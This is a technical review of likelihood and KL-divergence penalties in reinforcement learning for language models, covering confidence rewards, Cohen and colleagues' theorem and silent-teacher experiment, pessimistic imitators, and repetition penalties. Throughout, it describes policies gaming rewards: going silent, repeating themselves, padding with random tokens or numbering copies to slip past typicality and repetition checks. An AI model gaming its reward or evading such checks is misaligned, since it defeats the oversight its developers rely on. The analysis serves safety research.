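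The best policies usually gave the preferred answers a middling likelihood. A curve with a single bend fitted the relationship between likelihood and win probability with errors 24% to 26% smaller than those of a straight line. Adding the extra likelihood term to DPO made little difference when it didn't change the likelihood, and could worsen performance when it raised the likelihood.

The researchers found no significant correlation between likelihood and the length of the policies' answers, so length does not explain the pattern. Variety may explain part of it. Policies that gave preferred answers a lower likelihood tended to write more varied text, which was associated with better results up to a point. When likelihood fell too far, the policies began to produce irrelevant tokens or mix languages.

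The curve resembles the likelihood trap, but here the text is fixed and the policy's likelihood for it changes, so the policy can't raise the score by looping or stopping early. The curve also compares training runs and checkpoints that differ in other ways, so it doesn't establish that high likelihood itself caused the worse results.

Higher likelihood did help with factual recall. On two sets of trivia questions, policies that gave the preferred answers a higher likelihood also scored better. This fits the earlier evidence that likelihood is more useful when few answers are correct.

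### When rewarding confidence helps

Some policies improved greatly when trained only on their own confidence. The table compares training on the self-certainty reward of Zhao and colleagues with training on true answers. All the training problems were in mathematics, so LiveCodeBench tests whether the improvement carries over to programming.

| Model | Test | Before training | Self-certainty | True answers |
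|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.2% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GSM8K | 75.1% | 92.3% | 91.7% |

Training with self-certainty also improved the model faster at first. After ten steps, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 81.1% on GSM8K, compared with 75.8% when trained on true answers. A random reward severely damaged the same model, so training alone does not explain the gains.

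Before training, the smallest model responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Training mostly allowed it to use abilities it already had, so the jump from 0.2% to 71.1% can't mean that it learned mathematics from its own confidence. Moving toward more confident text can improve the output of a base model in that state.

Rewarding confidence can also improve a model that already answers coherently. If the model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts and spreads the other 60% over many different wrong answers, the correct answer is the most common, so majority voting rewards it. In the analysis by He and colleagues, a complete update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). At β = 1, one such update raises the probability of the correct answer from 40% to 64%, and five raise it to 99%. Real updates are smaller, but they also raise this probability.

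If the most common answer is wrong, the same process makes the model nearly certain to give it. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this in their analysis because each update measures it from the current policy. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, that answer's probability could not rise above 64% at β = 1, but it could get close to 100% at the much smaller values of β common in reasoning work.

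To see whether training corrects errors or only strengthens existing preferences, they trained the small Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding average log-probability. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in an answer that stayed right or stayed wrong. In the other three, its answer changed between right and wrong.

Yet training on errors can still help with other problems. He and colleagues selected 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong. Training the model on them by majority vote improved its scores on two sets of contest problems, even though the votes soon matched none of the true answers. The model must have learned something else useful, perhaps a better way to format or finish an answer.

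Collapse also depends on the amount of training data. Over 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those on 512 or more collapsed. Training on 40 contest problems without their answers improved results on those problems and on a second contest. He et al. suggest that a small set of problems changes the policy only locally. Jin et al. found a slower decline on 279 programming problems than on their full training set, but self-certainty still reduced accuracy from 16% to 10%.

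Training can also start with confidence as the reward and then switch to true answers. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on self-certainty for one pass through the data and on true answers for a second. It scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes on true answers, a difference of only 14 problems. On code, Jin and colleagues found no benefit from switching after 50 steps of self-certainty training (15.1%, compared with 15.4% for test-based training from the start). Switching after 105 steps was worse, at 12.0%, because the model had by then lost much of its reasoning and variety. With two of the other confidence rewards, switching late lowered the score by less than half a percentage point compared with switching at step 50, so the damage is not always so lasting.

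## How a policy near the base model can still be degenerate

Confidence rewards made text degenerate by directly favoring predictability, which a KL penalty does not do. An exactly optimal policy under a KL penalty produces degenerate text more often than the base model only if the reward favors such text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that in that case the penalty may be too weak to matter. A policy can change its behavior completely while staying close to the base model, because the base model only imitates the people who wrote its training text.

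Their argument has four premises.

1. A careful imitator can't rule out behavior just because the behavior is missing from its data.
2. Simple behavior is the hardest to rule out.
3. Policies that earn nearly the highest possible reward are simple.
4. Reinforcement learning can find and amplify whatever the imitator leaves possible.

### What an imitator leaves possible

The imitator in the argument is Bayesian. It holds many hypotheses about how people act, weights each by how accurate its predictions have been so far, and averages their predictions. In a new situation, hypotheses that have always made the same predictions may make different ones, and the old data doesn't determine which is right.

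Suppose an imitator predicts a teacher's lines in a conversation. It assigns a probability of 1 in 20,000 to the hypothesis that the teacher never speaks. Under its other hypotheses, the teacher stays silent on any turn with probability 1 in 1,000. The first silent turn then has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. Because that turn is strong evidence that the teacher never speaks, the surprisal falls to 3.0 nats on the second silent turn and 0.02 on the third. The total surprisal never exceeds 9.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 20,000, however long the silence lasts.

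Ordinary sampling would produce this silence about once in 20,000 conversations. But if silence earns a high reward, training can make it the policy's usual behavior with a KL divergence of at most 9.9 nats per conversation. The imitator uses the policy's silent turns as evidence about the teacher, the same mistake that keeps the KL penalty for loops low.

The second premise comes from how Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that no computer can run exactly, assigns its initial weights. It gives every computable hypothesis a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of the hypothesis's program in bits. A hypothesis whose program is 20 bits longer therefore starts with about a millionth of the weight. Adding "the teacher says nothing from now on" to any program takes few bits, so the resulting hypothesis starts with far more weight than one that adds an elaborate departure from normal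 teaching.

A policy can therefore be close to the base model without being close to the people the model imitates. Suppose people never do a certain thing, and the base model gives it a 1% probability. The KL divergence of the people from the base model is only 0.01 nats, so the base model is an excellent imitation by the usual training objective. A policy identical to the base model has zero KL divergence from it, but infinite KL divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do. Training a base model makes the people's divergence from it small, and a KL penalty controls the policy's divergence from the base model, but neither limits the policy's divergence from the people.

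### The theorem

The main theorem concerns what happens after an event that has never occurred before. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. After such an event E, some policy has an expected reward above any target v below the maximum, and its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its run is at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d bits

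where U is the reward function, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers a few standard pieces of code.

The proof builds a double for every hypothesis.

1. Take any program that predicts how people act. Write a second program that copies it until E happens, then searches for a policy with an expected reward above v and follows that policy.
2. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
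3. E has never happened, so the two programs have made identical predictions. No amount of past data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on programs that now pursue reward. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, which limits the KL divergence to Δ bits.

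If Δ is 100 bits, the limit is 69 nats, whether the policy goes on to write a thousand tokens or a million. Over a million tokens, that averages 0.00007 nats per token.

The term K(v × ξ) can be small even when a long history has a tiny probability, because the target v is adjustable and the product only has to be roughly right. For a history with a probability near 2^(−1,000,000), about 40 bits are enough to specify a product that puts v within 1% of the maximum.

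The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a round-numbered time step is an example of a simple event that hasn't happened yet. A policy could imitate people until then, using none of its KL allowance, and behave differently afterward.

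An optimizer with a KL allowance above Δ will get at least as much reward as the policy in the proof, so its reward will also be nearly the maximum. Whether this is harmful depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues assume, following earlier work, that nearly maximizing an imperfect reward is often harmful.

They still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities without taking logarithms. Under a limit on total variation, only reward-maximizing actions become more probable, even if the base model imitates people perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the base model gives zero probability.

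Even a perfect imitation would not remove every problem with KL penalties. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. Suppose the chance of a reward above R is 1/R². Moving 0.1% of a policy's probability to outputs with rewards above a million adds about 0.02 nats of KL divergence and raises the average reward by at least 1,000. Such a policy still behaves normally 99.9% of the time, so the optimization fails to make it more useful but doesn't make it degenerate. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light-tailed errors.

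### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on a dialogue between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a base model, wrote the student's lines, and the policy wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The KL limit also used Mixtral as its base model.

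They first tried the usual KL penalty with a fixed coefficient, but could not find a coefficient that worked. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became negligible. A coefficient large enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning at all. So they limited the policy's total KL divergence to either 10 or 20 nats per episode.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few empty turns used much of the budget, and later ones used very little. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode and likewise used almost no budget after the start. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing, and the policy did not always keep the conversation empty, but it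 still used nearly all its budget to move toward silence.

An empty exchange scores only a neutral 0.5, but the policy's reward was the sum of the scores, so many short, empty exchanges could earn more than a few longer, friendly ones. Suppose a friendly exchange takes 40 tokens and scores 0.9, and an empty one takes 8 tokens and scores 0.5. In 256 tokens, the policy can fit six friendly exchanges for a total of 5.4, or 32 empty ones for a total of 16.

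GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose which had the better teacher and which had the more complex or unpredictable one.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat policy and base model | 11.3% and 88.7% | 4.0% and 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy and base model | 15.3% and 84.7% | 29.0% and 71.0% |
| 20-nat policy and 10-nat policy | 17.7% and 82.3% | 14.3% and 85.7% |

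The policy with the larger budget was therefore both worse and simpler. The judge's preference for a teacher who speaks is unsurprising. The more important result is that very little KL divergence was enough to make the teacher silent.

Cohen and colleagues also infer that the policy was farther from real people than from Mixtral. If a policy always behaves in a certain way, its KL divergence from a reference distribution is at least the logarithm of one over the probability of that behavior under the reference. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." This is a guess, since nobody counted. Web text may also contain blank worksheets and script templates, where a speaker's name with nothing after it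 is less strange than in a conversation.

### Entry cost and running cost

Mixtral would rarely have started the silence, unlike the stock answers that can be a model's most probable output from the first word. But after a few empty turns, another empty turn was highly probable, as the low KL divergence on the later turns shows. A policy can therefore continue a behavior with almost no added KL penalty, even if the base model would rarely have started it.

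It helps to separate the cost of entering such a behavior from the cost of keeping it up. If entry costs C nats and each later token costs c, then over n tokens

total KL = C + cn

average KL per token = C/n + c

Suppose switching to a degenerate pattern adds 9 nats to the penalty, and each token after that adds 0.005 nats. Over more than 600 tokens, the total is smaller than for a mild change of style that adds 0.02 nats on every token.

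| Tokens | Switch, total | Switch, per token | Mild change, total | Mild change, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 | 0.095 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 0.014 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 0.0059 | 200 | 0.02 |

At 1,000 tokens, the switch has a lower average divergence per token than the mild change, even though it ruins nearly the whole text. A limit on the average allows a larger total divergence in a longer text, so any switch that adds a fixed amount is permitted once the text is long enough. A limit of 0.02 nats per token would permit this switch in any text longer than 600 tokens.

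To test the effect of length, Cohen and colleagues continued training with 512-token episodes and the same total KL budgets, which halved the average KL per token. The 10-nat policy gave empty responses about as often as before, and the 20-nat policy gave them more often, although a lower average might suggest more normal behavior. The 20-nat policy in long episodes and the 10-nat policy in short ones had the same average budget, about 0.04 nats per token of transcript, yet one gave empty responses more often than the other. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch total KL divergence rather than the per-token average.

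Other evidence suggests that a low average can hide a large change. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The next-token distribution had barely changed at more than 83% of token positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. On average, the changes were largest near the start of an answer, with a smaller rise near the end.

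The team then had the base model answer problems from the AIME mathematics contest, but let the less changed of the two trained versions choose the token wherever it and the base model disagreed strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per answer, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. In the opposite test, substituting about 29 tokens from the base model lowered the trained model's accuracy to 8%. Many of the substituted tokens looked as reasonable to a reader as the ones they replaced.

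In this case the few changed tokens made the answers better, so a few high-KL steps are not a sign of degeneration. Total KL measures how much a policy has changed but not whether the change is good. A limit on total KL can also block useful changes in long texts. For a 10,000-token text in the example, a limit of 100 nats would allow the degenerate switch but forbid the mild change of style.

A KL penalty discourages silence, whereas a raw likelihood penalty would favor it. But most of the KL penalty applies at the start, while the reward for silence keeps accumulating.

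### Weak points in the argument

The theorem is about Solomonoff induction, whereas Mixtral is a neural network trained on a finite corpus. Cohen and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that Solomonoff induction idealizes careful, open-minded prediction, so a failure there should worry anyone building more careful predictors. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) supports this kind of idealized model by citing research suggesting that large neural networks favor simple explanations. But the proof needs much more than a general preference for simplicity. It requires the imitator to consider every program, including one that searches for the policy with the highest reward.

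This makes the third premise the least secure. A program that searches for whatever maximizes reward is short, but its output may be elaborate, and a network that can't carry out the search can't predict that output. The experiment doesn't fill this gap because, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, silence is simple for reasons other than being optimal for the reward. They say the other three premises have some empirical support and this one is unverified. For degenerate text, the premise may not be needed, since a network readily predicts silence, loops and templates.

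The low penalty for silence has another possible explanation. An empty exchange repeats the same two lines, and repetition makes almost any text more probable, so the penalty could stay low because of copying rather than a careful predictor's uncertainty about human behavior. The setup may have encouraged this repetition, because Mixtral generated the student's lines at a temperature of 0.05. That is nearly greedy decoding, which is especially prone to loops. A student sampled at a normal temperature might have broken the silence more often.

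The reward also favored empty replies to an unusual degree. If the classifier's neutral score had counted as zero, they would have received no reward. A reward model trained on human preferences would probably give an empty answer a low score, though it might overrate some other pattern that adds little penalty as it continues.

Finally, the experiment used only one base model, one dialogue and one reward, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it got much less reward than the others. That is reasonable in a study of well-optimized policies, but the discarded run means that training doesn't always produce the switch.

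There seems to be no direct replication, but studies of AI agents trained over many turns have found related failures. *RAGEN* (2025) reports that agents went from varied reasoning to repetitive templates, which it calls the "Echo Trap". *RAGEN-2* (2026) describes a less visible form where reasoning remained varied for any one input but depended less and less on the input. Entropy stayed high, so monitoring it missed the problem. These results support the idea that training can produce templates and that an average can conceal them, but they don't show how much KL divergence the templates required.

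A commenter in *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base*, an online forum discussion, suggests that a KL penalty keeps individual sentences natural but does little to restrain a model's long-term plans, so a policy could write fluent paragraphs that lead up to blatant reward hacking. The entry-penalty calculation makes this plausible, because one improbable decision can add little to the penalty if ordinary prose follows from it.

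### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The pessimistic imitator keeps only the hypotheses that remain reasonably likely. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns, whereas a Bayesian imitator would use the average. These minimums usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

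Suppose three hypotheses about a teacher are still in play, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Prediction | Explain | Ask a question | Stay silent | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A (0.6) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis B (0.3) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis C (0.1) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – |
| Bayesian average | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.02 | – |
| Pessimistic minimum | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

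A policy that chooses silence incurs a penalty of 3.9 nats when the base model is the Bayesian average. The penalty is infinite when the base model is the pessimistic minimum, so any finite limit on the penalty rules out silence.

If the true description of the people is among the hypotheses kept, the minimum probability those hypotheses assign to any action can't exceed its true probability. Lowering the base probabilities can only raise a policy's KL divergence, so a policy within the KL budget relative to the pessimistic imitator is also within budget relative to the people themselves. The paper describes this as changing the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

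The guarantee holds only if the true description is among the hypotheses from the start, which is unlikely for real people. It also depends on a good choice of α, the parameter that sets how unlikely a hypothesis must be before the imitator drops it. The chance of ever dropping the true hypothesis is at most α divided by its prior weight, but designers don't know that weight. If α is too small, the imitator keeps too many hypotheses and asks for help more often because they disagree.

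Requests for help become rarer over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubes of the request probabilities has a finite expected value. They also tried the method on a toy travel agency that chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. With about half a million hypotheses, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. At one point, the remaining hypotheses gave a particular choice probabilities from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used the lowest. The proven bound is far looser than this performance and sets no practical limit. For the toy example, it is about 10⁵⁰ if the hypotheses begin equally likely.

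Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for language. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might omit an important hypothesis. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that runs on existing models. The method draws an output from one of several models and tends to accept it only if enough of the others give that output a similar probability. If no draw is accepted after R attempts, the method returns no answer.

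In the method's strictest setting, whether it accepts an output depends on the lowest probability that any model gives that output, as in the pessimistic imitator. More generally, if a designer expects s of the models to be safe, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. But Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, since each spreads its probability over different wordings. The method would then often refuse to answer. A pessimistic base model built from an ensemble of such models would ask for help just as often.

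A pessimistic base model would also limit what a policy can achieve. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something people can't. Another argued that people can sensibly reward an outcome, such as curing malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues largely accept this, and say they are aiming for "decently superhuman" performance that isn't catastrophic.

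Ebtekar and Cohen's alternative drops the KL limit and uses the same reasoning about simple new events as a safeguard. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers rewards as low as −L possible, where L is a large number. After a simple event that has never happened before, the agent still gives some weight to hypotheses in which that event leads to a reward of −L. If L is a million, a probability of about two in a million is enough to bring the agent's expected reward below −1, at which point a trusted mentor takes over.

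They prove that, with L large enough, the agent is never the first to cause a given simple event, and that it eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. As with the pessimistic imitator, no one can yet run this agent, and they report no experiments. The agent also treats good and bad surprises alike, so it would avoid a simple kind of success that none of its mentors had achieved.

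## Corrections to likelihood penalties and how they can fail

No one can yet run the pessimistic imitator on language, but there are simpler ways to correct a likelihood penalty. Some change how likelihood enters the score, others add a separate penalty for repetition, and a few measure unfamiliarity in another way. Most of them detect some kind of degenerate text in a fixed test set. Predicting what a policy would write after thousands of updates to optimize the corrected score is harder, and only a few of the studies below trained a policy to find out.

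### Upper cutoffs

The simplest correction withholds all credit from text that is too probable. Zhang and colleagues scored a text x as

log p(x) if log p(x) < α, and −∞ otherwise

They set α to −58.09, where human ratings stopped rising with likelihood. Their selective sampling method works in three steps.

1. Draw a text x from the model.
2. Discard it if log p(x) is above α.
3. Otherwise keep it with probability exp[(1/τ − 1)(log p(x) − α)], where τ is a temperature between 0 and 1.

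At τ = 0.5, a text at the cutoff always survives, and one 10 nats below it survives about once in 22,000 draws. The method therefore concentrates on text just under the cutoff, but human raters still scored its output poorly.

A toy example from the same paper shows that scoring the whole text can favor openings with a predictable ending. Suppose a model opens with A or B equally often. The two texts that begin with A have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and the two that begin with B have 0.25 each. Applying a temperature of τ = 0.5 to whole texts squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. This raises A's share from 50% to 58%, because one of its endings is very likely. Lowering the temperature token by token leaves the two openings equal. A policy rewarded for whole-text likelihood would learn to prefer openings like A.

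A cutoff is also easy to evade. The repetitive continuation about a phone menu had a log-probability of −23 over 30 tokens. Replacing four of those tokens with random ones, at 11 nats each, lowers it to about −64, which is below the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate cutoff for each prompt, which would be fairer to predictable prompts, but adding random tokens would still get repetitive text below it.

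### Two-sided typicality tests

A two-sided test rejects text that is too probable or too improbable. For a batch of M examples, Nalisnick and colleagues check whether

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H | ≤ ε

where H is the model's entropy. They estimate H from the average surprisal of the training examples, which worked better than using the model's own samples. To set ε, they draw many batches of held-out data and choose a gap that 99% of those batches stay within.

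The table shows how often the test flagged unfamiliar images. It flagged at most 5% of familiar batches.

| Model and training images | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 2% | 20% | 74% |
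| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST clothing | Printed letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Given ten images at once, the test detects the house numbers that a one-sided threshold accepts. It fails when the likelihoods coincide, as they did for the printed letters. It also failed to detect CIFAR-10 photographs with a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, where the photographs' average likelihood was even closer to the target than that of new faces.

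For text, a designer could turn the test into a penalty,

r(y) − β | s(y) − h |

where s(y) is the answer's average surprisal per token and h is a normal value. Loops and templates would then lose reward for being too predictable. But an average can come out right even if every part of the text is wrong.

Suppose ordinary answers average 3 nats per token. Tokens in an established loop have 0.1 nats each, and random tokens have 11. If a fraction f of the tokens is random, the average is normal when

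0.1(1 − f) + 11f = 3

which gives f ≈ 0.27. A 200-token reply with 147 loop tokens followed by 53 random ones has a total surprisal of 598 nats, or 2.99 per token. It pays almost no penalty, though no part of it is readable as an answer. Keeping the random tokens together at the end leaves the loop undisturbed. If the designer also forbids any token above 5 nats, the policy can use tokens at that limit for 59% of the reply.

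Checking the spread of surprisal would expose this crude padding, since hardly any of its tokens are near 3 nats. Nalisnick and colleagues tried a similar check on images, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare whole distributions of likelihoods. Under the ImageNet model, it flagged 89% of the CIFAR-10 batches of 25 images, compared with 74% for the typicality test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged none of the batches of 2.

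A page of random letters passes both a test of average surprisal and a test that compares each token's surprisal with the entropy at its position. Once it is clear that the letters are drawn evenly from the alphabet, even a perfect predictor gives each one a surprisal of log 26, or 3.26 nats, which is also the entropy at every position. The surprisal varies too little to look like that of prose, but a policy could mix random letters with loops and rare tokens until the variation looked normal too.

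### Likelihood ratios

If likelihood is high mainly because of features that most texts share, a designer can try to cancel those features with a second model. The score becomes

r(y) + β[log p(y | x) − log q(y)]

where x is the prompt and q is a background model. The mutual-information score that Li and colleagues used against "I don't know" has this form, with the reply's general likelihood as q. For images, Nalisnick and colleagues describe a 2019 method whose background model represents perturbed versions of the training data.

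The ratio lowers the score of generic replies because q also assigns them high probability. It does not lower the score of a copied prompt, because a message becomes much more probable once it has appeared in the conversation. Suppose a user's 30-token message has a surprisal of 60 nats on its own, but only 15 when it follows itself in the conversation. The ratio for repeating the message is then 60 − 15 = +45 nats.

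The ratio can also reward nonsense. If a garbled string has a log-probability of −200 under p and −260 under q, it scores +60. A good answer with −300 under p and −340 under q scores only +40. The ungrammatical replies that Li and colleagues saw came from the same weakness. A minimum for log p(y | x), adjusted for length, would rule out the worst strings but would not prevent copying.

### Compressed size

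A general-purpose compressor can serve as the background model. If C(y) is the compressed size of the answer in nats, the score is

r(y) + β[log p(y | x) + C(y)]

The bracket measures how many fewer nats the language model uses than the compressor. Serrà and colleagues found that image likelihood closely tracked compressed size. They used the same difference to detect unfamiliar images. The figures below, which are invented but plausible, show how this comparison might work on text.

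| Text | Surprisal per token | Compressed size per token | Saving per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 3.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Established loop | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Random tokens | 11.0 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| Memorized passage | 0.1 | 7.0 | 6.9 |

Loops, random tokens and any mixture of the two all score badly, which makes this a better defense against padding than a typicality test. The last row shows that a policy could still raise its score by reciting memorized text. A compressor isn't trained on web text, so it assigns a license agreement or a famous speech as much complexity as new prose, while the base model may have memorized the text. Using a smaller language model as the background would reduce the advantage of widely copied text, but the larger model would still have memorized some passages that the smaller one had not.

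### Repetition penalties in reinforcement learning

Designers can also penalize repetition directly, without relying on likelihood. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) did so in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* after a policy had begun to exploit its reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, with a reward that depended on length. A correct answer earned 2 points if it was very short, falling to 1 if it was very long. A wrong answer lost 10 points if it was very short and almost nothing if it was near the length limit.

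The training was meant to make the model think longer about hard problems. With enough training, the model instead lengthened its answers to these problems by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, a rough sign that it was trying fewer new approaches.

One correction gives a reward of −0.05 to each token in a sequence of 40 that repeats an earlier part of the answer. An answer with 200 repeated tokens therefore loses 10 points, as much as the worst wrong answer loses. Penalizing the repeated tokens themselves worked better than making a single deduction at the end. With the penalty, answers were shorter and scores on other tests improved.

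They also varied the discount factor γ. A penalty k tokens later is multiplied by γᵏ before it counts toward the current token. The differences were small. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 55.7% at γ = 1, 58.0% at 0.999 and 57.8% at 0.99, and γ = 0.99 also did worse than 0.999 on the other three tests.

This is good evidence that a repetition penalty can work while a policy is under pressure to repeat. But the pressure came from a length reward, and the run also had a weak KL penalty. Yeo and colleagues noticed that lower accuracy during training led to more repetition and needed a stronger penalty, so a fixed strength may not suit every stage of training.

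Numbering the copies of a repeated sentence defeats the rule against repeated 40-token windows. If a 20-token sentence begins with a new number each time, every window contains a number that has not appeared in that position before, so no window repeats. A likelihood penalty would also be small, because the base model can easily predict the next number. But the rule does penalize legitimate repetition, such as a long equation restated in a proof or a block of code quoted before a correction.

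### The Lempel-Ziv penalty

In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) base their measure of repetition on a family of compression algorithms that replace a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier copy. At each step, they add αΔ to the score the model gives each possible next token, where Δ is the change in compressed length, in bits, apart from terms that are the same for every token.

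| Next token | Δ |
|---|---|
| Absent from the last 512 tokens | log₂(vocabulary size) |
| Last seen δ tokens back, but not continuing a repeat | log₂ δ |
| Continues a repeat of length l that began d tokens back | log₂(1 + (d − l − 1)/(ld)) − 1 |

For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, Δ ranges from about −1 to 17. At the recommended α of 0.15, the penalties on two tokens can differ by at most 2.7, which changes their relative odds by a factor of about 15. Once a loop is established, the model can assign more than 99% of the probability to the loop's next token, and a factor of 15 would often leave that token the most likely. Under greedy decoding, the penalty probably works by preventing the early copies from accumulating.

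Ginart and colleagues tested two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on AIME problems and a set of difficult science questions. The Lempel-Ziv penalty removed practically all degenerate repetition, even at low temperatures, without reducing accuracy. It slowed QwQ-32B by only 0.03%.

The two standard penalties did worse. One subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token already used, and it still left repetition in up to about 4% of low-temperature answers. The other subtracts more each time a token appears. In long answers, it eventually suppressed common tokens that the model needed. QwQ-32B then began repeating one token until that token's penalty grew too large, and moved on to another.

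Ginart and colleagues expect the penalty to have trouble with requests that call for repetition, such as writing the letter "a" 100 times. It would also miss any loop longer than its 512-token window. Because they applied the penalty only while generating text, no policy could learn to exploit these gaps. Using Δ alone as a training reward would be risky, because text that never reuses a token within 512 tokens would score highest. A readable page of English can't do that, because it has to repeat "the" and commas.

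### Training the scorer against repetition

If a likelihood penalty favors loops because the base model expects them, retraining that model might remove the incentive. Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood training, which adds a second term to the ordinary loss at each position t:

−log p(xₜ | x₍<t₎) − α Σ log(1 − p(c | x₍<t₎))

The sum covers every earlier token c except the correct next one, so the loss falls as the model assigns them less probability. In a later stage, the model generates its own continuations, and the loss lowers the probability of tokens in any sequence the model repeats.

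Xu and colleagues, who measured how repetition reinforces itself, trained on artificial loops instead. Their method, DITTO, repeats a sentence from the corpus until it fills the model's context and applies the loss

−log(1 − | pₙ − λpₙ₋₁ |)

where pₙ is a token's probability in the nth copy. The loss is lowest when each copy is λ times as probable, token by token, as the one before. They compared the methods on Wikipedia text, using greedy decoding. MAUVE measures how close a set of texts is to human writing, with 1 the best score.

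| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, both stages | 7.6% | 0.05% | 26.0 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 24.3 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

Unlikelihood training removed more repetition, but its continuations often had little to do with the opening. Raters preferred DITTO's continuations in 65% of comparisons between the two.

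DITTO looks more promising as a fix for a likelihood penalty because it targets the drop in surprisal with each copy. At λ = 0.5, each token's surprisal should rise by log 2, or 0.69 nats, with every repetition. If training reached this target exactly, ten copies of the earlier 20-token sentence, which had a surprisal of 60 nats the first time, would total about 1,220 nats instead of 82, an average of 6.1 nats per token. In the experiments, the probability of repeated sentences dropped quickly with each copy under DITTO, whereas it kept rising after unlikelihood training.

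Text also needs some repetition, such as an article reusing its subject's name. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of that name wherever it is not the next word. DITTO penalizes only repeated sentences and alternates with ordinary training, so the model can still learn which words should recur. The model's perplexity on real articles improved. The best setting was λ = 0.5 for Wikipedia text and a milder 0.9 for news summaries.

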